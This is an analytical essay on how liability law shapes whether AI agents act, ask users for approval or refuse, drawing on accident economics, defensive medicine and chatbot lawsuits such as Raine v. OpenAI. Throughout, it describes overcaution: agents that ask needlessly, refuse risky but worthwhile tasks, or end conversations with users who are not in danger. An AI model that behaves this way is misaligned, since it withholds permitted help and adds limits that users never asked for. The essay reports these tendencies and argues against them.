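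An agent can also search for the answer itself before asking anyone. In an example in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the best policy is to ask at once if the fee for submitting a question is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8. A developer that felt only a quarter of a fee of 8, or 2, would have its agent ask after at most one failed search. An agent that asks too readily can therefore do less of the work itself as well as interrupt more.

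### Care and activity

Economists who study accidents separate how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Shavell set out the distinction in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, using drivers and pedestrians. A driver who must pay for every accident, as under strict liability, has a reason to drive carefully and to skip trips that aren't worth the risk. Under negligence, a driver who takes proper care pays nothing, so liability gives them no reason to skip those trips.

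For an agent, care includes testing, asking and writing better prompts. Activity is the number of tasks the agent takes on, so refusing a task reduces activity. This difference explains why strict liability can lead to refusals that a negligence rule would avoid.

Suppose a court applies the negligence standard accurately, comparing costs to society. Buying a hose for the common machine without asking is reasonable, so the developer owes nothing if the purchase goes wrong. Buying one for the old machine without asking is negligent, but asking first is reasonable. The developer therefore acts without asking for the common machine and asks about the old one, where its only cost is the 50 cents of annoyance. Both choices are right, even though the user's approval removes all of the developer's liability for the old machine.

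Strict liability does better than negligence when a task isn't worth doing at all. If the old machine is nearly dead, a new hose might be worth only $5 to society and $1 to the developer. Asking costs society $9, so the agent should refuse. Under negligence, the developer has the agent ask, because it pays only its 50 cents and makes the sale. Under strict liability, it faces a $7.50 bill, so the agent refuses.

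Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, worries more about unnecessary refusals. He imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it may make the model "clam up" far more often than is good for users as a whole. If it must pay only when giving the answer was unjustified, its interests align better with everyone else's.

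Shavell answers this kind of objection by proposing to keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would still block the particular answers that might get it sued. The hose model supports his reply, because a general grant leaves the profit from each hose at $3 and the developer still refuses. The government would have to subsidise the individual risky tasks, and it is unlikely to know which ones those are.

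Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover the decision to take on a dangerous activity. He argues that a court could treat releasing a risky model as careless in itself. That seems plausible for a major release, but less so for the thousands of small decisions about which tasks an agent accepts. His own example of a trucker who takes a longer, prettier route illustrates the problem, because few judges would let a jury decide whether the view was worth the extra risk to pedestrians.

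### When users can prevent the harm too

So far, users in the model catch 30% of errors regardless of who pays for the rest. But someone who expects compensation has less reason to read the prompt. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) describe this problem using a maker who bears a share *s* of any loss and a user who bears 1 − *s*. Each spends money on safety until another dollar would save them only a dollar of their own expected losses. If the maker bears the whole loss, it takes the right amount of care but the user has no financial reason to take any, and the reverse is true if the user bears it all. No split in between gives both the full incentive.

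This is probably the best argument for an approval discount. The user with the flooded kitchen gets all $1,000 back if *b* = 1 but loses $800 if *b* = 0.2, so a lower *b* may lead them to check the part number more carefully. If that doubled *d* to 60%, asking about the old machine would cost society $6 instead of $9. The argument mostly fails if the water ruins a neighbour's ceiling and the user doesn't expect to pay for it.

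Making each side compensate the other doesn't give either the full incentive to prevent accidents, though other rules can. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers two fully self-driving cars that collide and do $25,000 of damage to each owner, which costs society $50,000. If each owner must compensate the other, each pays $25,000 and receives $25,000, so each bears the same loss as with no liability. Making the manufacturers strictly liable doesn't help, because they pass on the $25,000 through a charge per mile while the owners receive compensation for their own damage. Each side still treats a $50,000 accident as a $25,000 one, so people buy cars that are too unsafe and travel too far in them.

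Shavell's solution is to pay the damages to the state. Each owner then bears $25,000 of uncompensated damage and another $25,000 in liability, directly or through the manufacturer's charge, so both have a reason to consider the whole $50,000. His result depends on accidents in which both sides cause and suffer harm, so it would apply better to two people's agents that botch a trade with each other than to the neighbour's ceiling.

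Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, object that victims would have little reason to sue if the state kept the money. Under their alternative, a careless operator pays for the accident, a careless victim bears the loss, and the manufacturer pays if both were careful. In their model, everyone takes proper care, and the manufacturer invests properly in safety because it pays for the accidents that remain.

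In the hose example, the developer would pay for the whole loss if the user had checked the part number sensibly and still missed the mistake, but the user would bear the loss if they had clicked without looking. Guerra and colleagues count ignoring a robot's alerts as carelessness, so the rule would probably work badly if the agent sent hundreds of prompts. Most users would ignore some of them, and the developer would avoid paying when its prompts were least useful.

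The closest formal model of the choice between acting and asking is in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024). A manufacturer decides how many situations its AI handles without the user. Harm occurs only when the user has to step in, and users pay less attention as the AI does more. In the paper's numerical example, the manufacturer's profits if it sells to everyone are as follows:

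| AI's autonomy | Chance that the user must step in | Profit with no liability | Profit with strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 11 | −1 |
| High | 20% | 7 | 1 |

In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, strict liability makes the manufacturer choose the more autonomous product, which hands fewer decisions back to the user. This choice is also better for society, with a total cost of 39 rather than 41. In the hose model, by contrast, introducing liability made the developer ask more. The results differ because Obidzinski and Oytana's manufacturer still pays for what goes wrong after a handover, and the errors come from inattentive users, so it wants to keep the work away from them. The effect of liability therefore depends largely on whether the developer remains liable after a handover, and on whether the agent or the user makes more mistakes.

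The example also shows a drawback of relying on higher prices. A quarter of the users don't realise that their attention will slip, and will pay at most 32 for the autonomous product. The rest will pay 42. Under strict liability, the manufacturer earns slightly more by charging 42 and losing that quarter of the market.

### What pilots did when they could no longer sue

Small aircraft provide unusually clean evidence on whether users take more care when the manufacturer is no longer liable. In 1994 the US Congress exempted manufacturers from product liability claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old. A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it built 18 years earlier, so if accidents changed abruptly at that age after 1994, the likely reason is that owners and pilots changed their behavior.

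Helland and Tabarrok used records from 1982 to 2003 on 20,000 aircraft sampled from a fleet of more than 210,000. They oversampled planes that had crashed, because accidents are rare, and then weighted the results to match the whole fleet. After allowing for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture, they estimated that losing the right to sue reduced the yearly chance of an accident by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%.

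They got almost the same figure from planes that turned 18 after the law had passed. The effect disappeared when they pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987, which suggests that turning 18 was not itself the cause. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 gave a fall of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant. The main effect was about 13.6% in the version published in 2012, according to Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

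Some of the improvement came from flying less. The 2008 paper estimates that the share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5% and night flying by about 67%, although night flying was already a small part of the total. Pilots also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. If users of AI agents responded the same way to an approval discount, some would read the prompts more carefully and others would stop giving the agent risky jobs.

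The effect on agents might well be weaker. Pilots have training, know their aircraft and can decide not to take off at night. They also had a strong reason to avoid crashing before the law changed, which makes it striking that they responded at all. Someone who sees only a part number and an "approve" button may not know how to be more careful, and making that person pay would then raise *d* very little.

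Liability also affected aviation safety by raising aircraft prices. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. The fleet grew older, and they estimate that its age raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built planes, which crash more often.

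The hose model leaves out this kind of substitution because nobody in it fits a hose after a refusal. If the user instead guesses which hose to buy, with a 3% chance of getting it wrong, the expected damage is $30. That is more than the $20 lost by doing without a hose, and three times the expected damage if the agent had bought it.

### Relaxing the assumptions

**The developer knows the risk.** Suppose instead that the developer can't tell old machines from common ones and gets equal numbers of orders for each. The average expected harm is $5.50, and a developer with *a* = *b* = 1 refuses every order, including the ones it would have filled safely. Better estimates of *p* would therefore prevent some refusals without any change in the law.

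Those estimates are hard to make. Chen and colleagues tested whether models could sort agents' steps into ones to execute, ask about or refuse. The strongest general-purpose models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were right 70% to 73% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 asked needlessly about only 3.7% of the steps it should have executed, but went ahead with more than 57% of the steps it should have asked about. Newer models may do better.

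Their own system has a single setting that changes when the agent asks instead of acting. Changing it requires no retraining and leaves refusals unchanged. They intended it for differences in risk, such as those between medical records and a personal scratchpad. A company's lawyers could also use it to make an agent ask more often, so a change in liability could affect behaviour quickly.

**Asking takes the user's time, but in a long task it can save more time than it takes.** In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Checks during the task, placed where a model predicted they would save the most time, cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. An early check can stop one error from spoiling every later step, so the benefit should shrink as agents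 make fewer mistakes.

Negligence produced the right choices only on the assumption that courts make no mistakes about when a question was worthwhile. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of error, and acting costs society $5 while asking costs $5.50. The agent should act. But the developer will have it ask if approval would protect the developer completely and a jury has more than a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the agent should have asked. Doctors face a similar temptation to order tests that protect them in court. Ramakrishnan accepts that errors and legal costs can make negligence deter too much, and suggests that judges dismiss more weak claims early.

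**The developer can pay.** If a developer can't cover the full loss, its agent will tend to ask too rarely. When an action has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss, the expected harm is $10, and asking is better for society. But a start-up with only $50,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected liability if the agent acts is 50 cents. With no approval discount, asking would cost it 85 cents, so the agent acts.

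Ramakrishnan gives an example on a much larger scale, with a developer worth $5 billion and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. A $10 million safety programme would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 1%, and a $200 million programme would reduce it to 0.1%. The total cost to society, including expected harm, is about $2 billion with the cheaper programme and $400 million with the more expensive one. Under strict liability, however, the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so its own expected cost is about $60 million with the cheaper programme and $205 million with the more expensive one. Under negligence, the developer has a better reason to choose the more expensive programme, because a jury might then find that it took reasonable care and let it keep its assets.

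Both the law and customers can penalize a manufacturer for an AI's mistakes. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025), users who judge an AI's accuracy correctly pay less for a less accurate one, so the manufacturer has the right incentive even when users bear all the liability. If users trust the AI too much, the price no longer reflects the real risk, and giving the manufacturer a share of the liability can help.

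The damage a mistake does to a developer's reputation can have a similar effect. Suppose the hose developer has no legal liability but loses future business worth 30% of any damage, whether or not the user approved. It would start asking at $5.56 of expected harm, close to the ideal $6.67, and would make the right choice for both machines. The 30% figure is invented, and customers may never hear about damage to a neighbour's ceiling unless someone sues. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence claims can expose such failures better than strict liability claims can, because plaintiffs have to investigate what the company did wrong.

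## What doctors do when they can be sued

The hose model assumes that anyone who expects to pay for mistakes will act to lower their own costs. Few studies have measured this directly in AI developers, but economists have studied it in doctors for decades. A doctor, like an agent, can go ahead, check further or decline. Newswise's *defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*, which summarises a survey of specialists in Pennsylvania, defines defensive medicine as a departure from sound medical practice caused mainly by the threat of malpractice suits.

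Defensive medicine takes two forms. Assurance means doing more than the patient needs, such as ordering extra tests, making extra referrals and keeping longer records. Avoidance means turning away risky patients or declining risky procedures. Some economists call these positive and negative defensive medicine, as in *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation*. Both have rough counterparts in AI.

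| What the doctor does | Form | What an AI agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a scan that probably won't change the treatment | Assurance | Looks up the part number a third time |
| Writes longer notes and gets a signature | Assurance | Asks for approval and logs the answer |
| Refers the patient to a specialist | Assurance | Tells the user to consult a professional |
| Avoids a risky procedure | Avoidance | Lists the hoses but won't buy one |
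| Turns away a risky patient | Avoidance | Refuses the task |

*The occurrence, types, reasons, and mitigation strategies of defensive medicine among physicians* (Kakemam, Arab-Zozani and colleagues, 2022) describes assurance as usually harmless to patients and avoidance as harmful, but its own examples make that hard to accept. It classes unnecessary biopsies and endoscopies as assurance, though both are invasive, and Caesarean sections without a medical reason as avoidance, though the doctor is doing more rather than less.

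The categories are just as unclear for AI, since users may click through a prompt without reading it, and those who are refused help may simply guess. Counting a developer's prompts and refusals therefore won't show whether its agent has become safer.

### What doctors say about themselves

Most doctors tell researchers that they practise defensively. Kakemam and colleagues reviewed 27 studies covering 14,603 physicians, and the reported rates ranged from 6.7% among Dutch neurosurgeons to 99.8% among general practitioners in Iran. The Dutch figure comes from just 45 people, who also had a rate of 64.4%, presumably for a different behaviour. Much of the spread probably reflects differences in what the researchers asked.

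Yılmaz Başer, Başer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 128 emergency specialists in Türkiye between April and June 2026 for *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*. Only 16.4% had been involved in a malpractice lawsuit, but 84.4% felt some fear of one, and 76.6% had reconsidered at least one medical decision because they might be sued. More than four-fifths said the worry affected their use of imaging and their record-keeping. About a third avoided patients who seemed likely to sue.

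On a scale from 1 to 5, answers averaged about 3.8 for the assurance questions and 2.8 for the avoidance questions. More anxious doctors reported more assurance (a correlation of 0.38), but the correlation between anxiety and avoidance (0.14) was too weak to distinguish from chance. Yılmaz Başer and colleagues point out that emergency doctors generally have to see whoever comes in. An AI developer is usually free to refuse a task, so these doctors are probably a poor guide to how often an agent would refuse.

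The doctors who answer such surveys may also be unrepresentative, because those who worry about lawsuits have more reason to respond. Yılmaz Başer and colleagues recruited through social media, messaging groups and a congress with about 1,300 participants, and could not calculate a response rate.

A bigger problem is that a survey can't show what the doctor would have done without the threat of a lawsuit. A doctor who orders one defensive scan a year can truthfully give the same survey answer as one who orders a defensive scan every day. Doctors can also order a scan for medical, legal and financial reasons at once. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* (2025) notes that economic incentives may contribute to care that doctors call defensive. Doctors may therefore be sincere but mistaken when they attribute a scan to fear of being sued.

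Estimates shrink when researchers look at individual orders. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* cites a study in which 28% of physicians' orders and 13% of costs were judged at least partly defensive. This is compatible with over 90% of doctors reporting the practice, but it is a much smaller problem than the 90% suggests. Because some of those orders may be only partly defensive, it is also unclear how many would disappear if nobody could sue. A developer's explanation of why its model refuses something calls for the same caution, because it is also a self-report and can be tested only by seeing whether the model's behaviour changes after the law does.

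### Soldiers who couldn't sue

Almost every American patient can sue for malpractice, so researchers have few patients who can't sue to use as a comparison. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found an exception in the US Military Health System, which insures service members and their families. Federal law prevents active-duty patients from suing their doctors or the government over malpractice when active-duty physicians treat them at a hospital on a military base. Retirees and family members can sue over care at the same hospital. All patients, including those on active duty, can sue over care at a civilian hospital under contract with the military.

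According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), Frakes and Gruber examined the records of nearly 12 million beneficiaries from 2003 to 2013, concentrating on people admitted to hospital. They compared service members, who couldn't sue over care on base, with family members, who could sue over care on or off base. Military hospitals might treat everyone differently, so the researchers subtracted the on-base difference for family members from the difference for service members. If care on base cost 3% less for family members and 8% less for service members, for example, the 3% would reflect the hospital and the other five points could reflect the missing right to sue.

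Service members might still end up in a base hospital for reasons related to their health. Closures of base hospitals helped with this problem because patients don't choose when a hospital closes. Frakes and Gruber's online appendix lists 15 closures, which on average reduced a nearby patient's chance of receiving inpatient care at any military hospital by 23%. Service members who went to a civilian hospital instead gained the right to sue, while family members who did the same already had it. After the closures, a cost-weighted measure of service members' treatment rose by about 3% to 4% relative to other patients'.

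Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5%, mostly in diagnosis. Patients who couldn't sue received 22% less diagnostic testing and did no worse on the available measures, including deaths and readmissions. If the extra tests given to patients who could sue didn't help them, those tests were like an approval prompt that catches no mistakes.

Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive", and the size of the effect varies across the analyses in the appendix. The estimates ranged from about 2% to 4% for conditions that patients could not easily put off, and from about 4% to 13% when the sample included children and older people. Immunity was associated with less treatment in all of these analyses. The finding of no harm is less certain, because only about 0.5% of patients died within 90 days and the population was healthier than average. NBER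 reports that the researchers did not consider their results on quality conclusive.

The research team concluded in *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study, that defensive medicine is real but has a limited effect on American health spending. The 5 percent figure is much smaller than the surveys suggest.

Part of the effect on urgent conditions remained when Frakes and Gruber compared patients of the same doctor, which suggests that doctors noticed which patients could sue. A developer could make such distinctions far more easily, because it often knows which state or country a user is in and which contract they accepted. It could then have its agent ask for approval more often where that approval would help the developer more in court.

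### When lawsuits prevent operations

Fear of a lawsuit can also make doctors do less. Frakes and Gruber found that doctors with immunity in the same military system performed about 4% more Caesarean sections, according to MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?*. Gruber attributes this to doctors' worry about "errors of commission", meaning harm from something they did rather than something they left out.

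An agent that buys the wrong hose or signs a false declaration also errs by acting rather than by failing to act. Caesareans may therefore be a better guide than diagnostic scans to whether liability makes an agent act less on its own.

Civilian births show a similar pattern. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) compares the effects of two reforms usually grouped together as protections for defendants, using a 10% sample of birth records from 1989 to 2001 in states that had changed their liability laws. One reform capped damages for pain and suffering. The other limited joint and several liability, so that a victim could collect full damages from one defendant only if that defendant was at least 50% at fault.

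| Reform | Caesarean sections | Preventable complications |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | Up about 5% | Up about 6% |
| Limit on joint and several liability | Down about 7% | Down about 13% |

A Caesarean brought in roughly twice the fee of a normal delivery, which gave doctors a reason to operate in borderline cases. Currie and MacLeod argue that fear of liability had kept some doctors from doing so, and that a cap on damages therefore led to more operations and less care. They found no effect on complications that doctors can't prevent, such as breech birth, which supports the idea that doctors were taking less care. Newborns' health scores didn't change either. The effect on preventable complications is the least reliable of the four results, because it weakened when they left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas.

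The timing is also consistent with doctors responding to liability. Caesarean rates fell in the 12 months before courts struck down caps on damages for pain and suffering, as though doctors expected the rulings. When a court strikes down a cap, doctors can face uncapped damages for births that took place while the cap was still in force.

Applying the result for joint and several liability to AI takes more care. Currie and MacLeod's explanation is that the old rule let hospitals pay for doctors' mistakes and vice versa, while the reform tied each doctor's liability more closely to that doctor's own conduct. But the hospital was usually the defendant with the money. With an AI agent, that defendant is usually the developer, and limiting its liability would leave victims with more of the loss whenever the user can't pay.

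A 50% threshold also rewards a defendant for staying just under it. In the ferry fire, if the user were penniless, a developer with 50% of the fault would owe $90,000 under such a rule, but only $49,000 with 49%. An approval click that moved one point of fault to the user could therefore save the developer $41,000. Currie and MacLeod expected hospitals near the threshold to improve their practices, and a developer might do the same, but adding an approval prompt would often be cheaper.

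### Whether the threat improves care

Defensive medicine would be easier to justify if the threat of lawsuits also made patients safer. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether it does, some of which measured several outcomes.

| Outcome | Studies | No link with liability risk | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth outcomes | 16 | 9 | 7 |
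| Deaths outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety incidents and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues concluded that more liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. In an accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, Sage and Underhill found the review convincing but thought its method might have biased it towards finding no effect. The review pooled subtle changes in state law with very different measures of risk, such as insurance premiums and the number of claims. Doctors often don't know their state's law or notice when it changes, so researchers may learn little from a small reform about how doctors would respond to a threat they understood.

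Sage and Underhill also question the direction of cause and effect. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of liability risk included the number or cost of claims, or the cost of insurance. Careless hospitals attract more claims. If claims also lead hospitals to take more care, the two effects could cancel out and the studies would show no link. Studies of changes in the law are less prone to this problem.

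Frakes and Jena (2016) used hospital records to study how treatment changed when states changed their malpractice laws. Their evidence suggests that treatment may improve when the law starts to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard. They found no sign that it got worse when states adopted rules that arguably tolerate lower-quality care, or when states capped damages. The standard doctors must meet may therefore matter more than how much they pay for falling short. For an AI agent, a court that asked whether prompting the user could have caught the error might do more good than one that only awarded larger damages, which could just lead developers to add more prompts.

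There is also some evidence that defensive care protects doctors from malpractice claims. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?* reports that higher-spending doctors faced fewer claims in six of seven specialties. In internal medicine, the fifth of doctors who spent least, about $19,000 per hospital stay, had a 1.5% chance of an alleged malpractice incident the following year, compared with 0.3% for the fifth who spent most, about $39,000 per stay. The researchers adjusted for differences in patients, but the higher spenders might still be better doctors or have more trusting patients.

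The same research found that obstetricians who performed more Caesareans faced fewer claims. This is hard to reconcile with the military study, in which doctors with immunity operated more. If operating protects doctors from lawsuits, those with immunity should operate less. The studies of immunity and legal reform deserve more weight because they show what happens when the threat of a lawsuit changes. Still, a doctor who has seen the pattern in claims might reasonably believe that more treatment is legally safer, and that belief is enough to lead them to treat more.

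### Where developers differ from doctors

American doctors seldom pay damages themselves. Currie and MacLeod explain that claims rarely exceed a doctor's insurance, and that insurers set premiums by specialty and area rather than the doctor's own record. Insurance doesn't cover the lost time, the stress or the harm to a doctor's reputation, so a doctor has much more reason to care whether they are sued than whether a jury assigns them 50% or 60% of the fault.

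A developer that covers its own losses, or whose premiums rise with its claims, loses money when it is held liable. If a user's approval reduces that liability, the reduction is worth more to the developer than a similar shift in blame would be to most doctors, which should push developers further towards asking for approval. A developer with full insurance at a flat premium would have incentives closer to a doctor's.

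Fees probably strengthen defensive testing without being its whole cause. Doctors who charge per service earn money from an extra test, whereas an extra prompt annoys the developer's customers, so on payment alone developers should be less inclined towards assurance than doctors are. But military doctors are more likely than others to be on a salary, and Frakes and Gruber still found more testing of patients who could sue. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* (2026) cites behavioural data in which the threat of fault liability led doctors to provide more services under any payment system.

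Developers' financial incentives look more like those of an obstetrician paid to perform a Caesarean. Customers pay for an agent because it finishes the job, so profit encourages the developer to let it act, while liability discourages this. A developer can also refuse an entire category of work with one change to a model, without ever meeting the people it turns away. This makes avoidance easier for developers than for emergency doctors, and chatbots' refusals are an obvious place to look for it.

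Doctors also seem to fear lawsuits more than the odds or the money would justify. In *The practice of defensive medicine among hospital doctors in the United Kingdom*, 90% of doctors had indemnity cover and only 14% had ever been sued, yet 78% reported practising defensively. Sage and Underhill attribute much of what doctors believe about liability to rumours, anecdotes and political messaging. The Turkish survey fits that account. Among doctors with a colleague who had faced a lawsuit, 83% had reconsidered a medical decision for legal reasons, compared with 54% of the rest. The doctors who had been through a lawsuit were less likely to have reconsidered a decision than those who hadn't, but only 21 doctors were in the first group.

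A large developer has lawyers and claims records, so it should overreact less than a frightened doctor and respond more precisely to the law. But a company that understands the approval discount can also design its agents to obtain it. Few cases about agents have been decided so far, and a single well-publicised verdict could alarm a company much as a colleague's lawsuit alarms a doctor, except that the company's reaction would affect all its users at once.

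Courts use medical custom to define negligence, which Currie and MacLeod describe as care below the community standard. If most local doctors order a scan, one who skips it takes a legal risk even if the scan is useless, so a defensive habit can become the legal minimum. Until developers of AI agents have a settled custom to point to, they have a reason to make their agents ask users more than necessary. They can also copy a competitor's confirmation screen within weeks. Once they all have, a developer that removes a useless prompt will have to explain why it stopped asking.

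Rules about proof could add to this pressure. In 2002 China's Supreme People's Court reversed the burden of proof in medical injury cases. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* links the change to defensive practice in some hospitals, but offers no comparison that would isolate the cause. The EU's new presumptions of defect don't go as far, but they give software developers a similar reason to keep records of everything a user approved.

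The biggest difference between doctors and developers is probably scale. Many doctors face few or no lawsuits in their careers, so they can't learn much from their own record about which precautions work. If the parts agent buys a million hoses for common machines at an error rate of 0.1%, the developer can forecast about 1,000 wrong hoses and $1 million of damage, and include that loss in the price. It can also show a new prompt to half of its users and count how many mistakes each half catches.

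Measuring results helps a developer get better at whatever the law rewards. A developer that pays in full for errors that users approve can use the experiment to find the prompt that prevents the most floods. If it pays only 20% after approval, it may use the same experiment to find the one that gets the most approvals for the least annoyance. Some developers may also prefer not to run the experiment, because a record showing that they knew a prompt didn't work would help a plaintiff.

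Mello and colleagues support making hospitals, rather than individual doctors, primarily responsible for malpractice on their premises. Sage and Underhill also think reforming organisations' liability would probably improve quality more than individual liability does, because research on medical errors points to organisational causes more than to individual carelessness. A hospital can change its procedures in ways that a single doctor can't. A developer is already in the hospital's position, which is a reason to expect liability to do more for the safety of AI agents than it has apparently done for patients. An approval discount would move losses back to individuals and so give up part of that advantage.

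## Lawsuits over chatbots and the line between caution and paternalism

AI developers have faced dozens of lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to their chatbots. These cases are the closest thing to a direct test of whether liability makes an AI withhold more. Because a chatbot mostly talks, withholding means refusing to answer a question, ending a conversation or sending the user to someone else. Companies have restricted what minors can do and changed how their chatbots respond to people in distress. There is much less evidence that the lawsuits have made chatbots more guarded with adults in general.

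### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company runs Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters, and Garcia alleged that her son's intimate conversations with them led to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including product liability and negligence, but the parties settled in January 2026 before trial.

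Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. It blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The lawsuits were probably only part of the cause, because the company also struggled to bring in revenue and had lost its founders and dozens of other employees to Google in 2024.

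The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, encouraged his plans and gave him harmful information. Their *First Amended Complaint* brings claims for defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence. The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that OpenAI never had ChatGPT end a conversation.

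*Raine* is now part of a coordinated group of cases in San Francisco. The group had twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), and 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would defeat the strict liability claims but not the negligence claims.

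State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight mainly accuse OpenAI of promoting unsafe products as safe. The alleged harms include suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

### "He broke the terms"

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It points to suicidal thoughts that he reported having for years before he used the chatbot, and says ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

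It also attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to an excerpt of the filing published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI's terms forbid asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm, and users agree not to treat its output as their only source of truth. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied in PC Gamer that OpenAI was faulting a boy for using ChatGPT the way it was designed to work.

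The misuse argument looks weak. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to people who mention suicide, so it can hardly call such conversations unforeseeable. At most, a California jury might reduce the damages because of the misuse. The terms of use are unlikely to offer much defense against a claim over a death, especially if the person was a minor. A rule against discussing self-harm also looks a lot like blame shifting, since having agreed to the rule months earlier doesn't help a teenager in crisis prevent the harm.

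The 100 referrals are a better defence because they are evidence of care. But like an approval click, each referral can help OpenAI in court even if the user never calls the crisis line. The Raines argue that such messages made things worse by giving a false impression of safety while the conversation continued.

Ateev Mehrotra, who helped study how chatbots answer questions about suicide, made a related complaint to Fortune (2025). A clinician who thinks a patient is in danger can have them held for treatment. Most chatbots, he said, "put it right back on the person" by giving them a phone number. His study tested single questions, not long conversations, so it provides little evidence about what happens after the referral.

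### Why plaintiffs ask for refusals

Many states require a plaintiff who alleges a design defect to identify a reasonable alternative design. California also lets a plaintiff win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines make both arguments, and a specific alternative design helps with either.

According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raines want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when a user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm. They also want mandatory age verification and parental controls. OpenAI already blocks requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, so the Raines argue that it could have done the same for self-harm.

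That is an effective argument to put to a jury, because a block either exists or it doesn't, and OpenAI has already shown that it can build one. Most clinicians would probably want something closer to a more skillful handling of the conversation, but that is much harder to specify, and OpenAI could answer that it was trying. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to ask for the safeguard that is easiest to describe, which may not be the one that works best.

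A hard stop can interrupt many people who aren't in danger. Suppose 1,500 of every million conversations involve someone in real danger, and OpenAI's software detects 90% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. A hard stop would end 1,350 conversations with people in danger and 9,985 with people who weren't, such as a nurse revising for an exam or a man whose brother died last year. About 88% of the interruptions would be mistakes, and it is very unclear whether the other 12% would help the people in danger.

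A chatbot that withholds dangerous details, asks how the person is doing and helps them reach someone would inconvenience those 9,985 people very little. Anthropic took roughly this view in August 2025, when it let some Claude models end abusive conversations but told them not to do so when a user might be at risk of self-harm.

Outside advisers have been less careful. EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms* recommends that AI companies end sessions automatically at the first sign of emotional distress. This would leave less conversation to quote in court, but it would also cut users off just because they were sad.

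Plaintiffs have also attacked OpenAI's written rules against overcaution. The Raines call an instruction to "assume best intentions" a design defect, saying it stopped ChatGPT from recognising an obvious crisis. Edelson says OpenAI twice changed its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to require them to discuss self-harm, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. Developers might conclude that publishing a strict rule is legally safer than publishing a sensible one.

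Nobody sues a developer because its chatbot refused to talk to them. Someone who ends up worse off because of the refusal has almost no legal claim, since the developer generally had no duty to answer. As in the hose model, refusing costs the developer only the profit it would have made.

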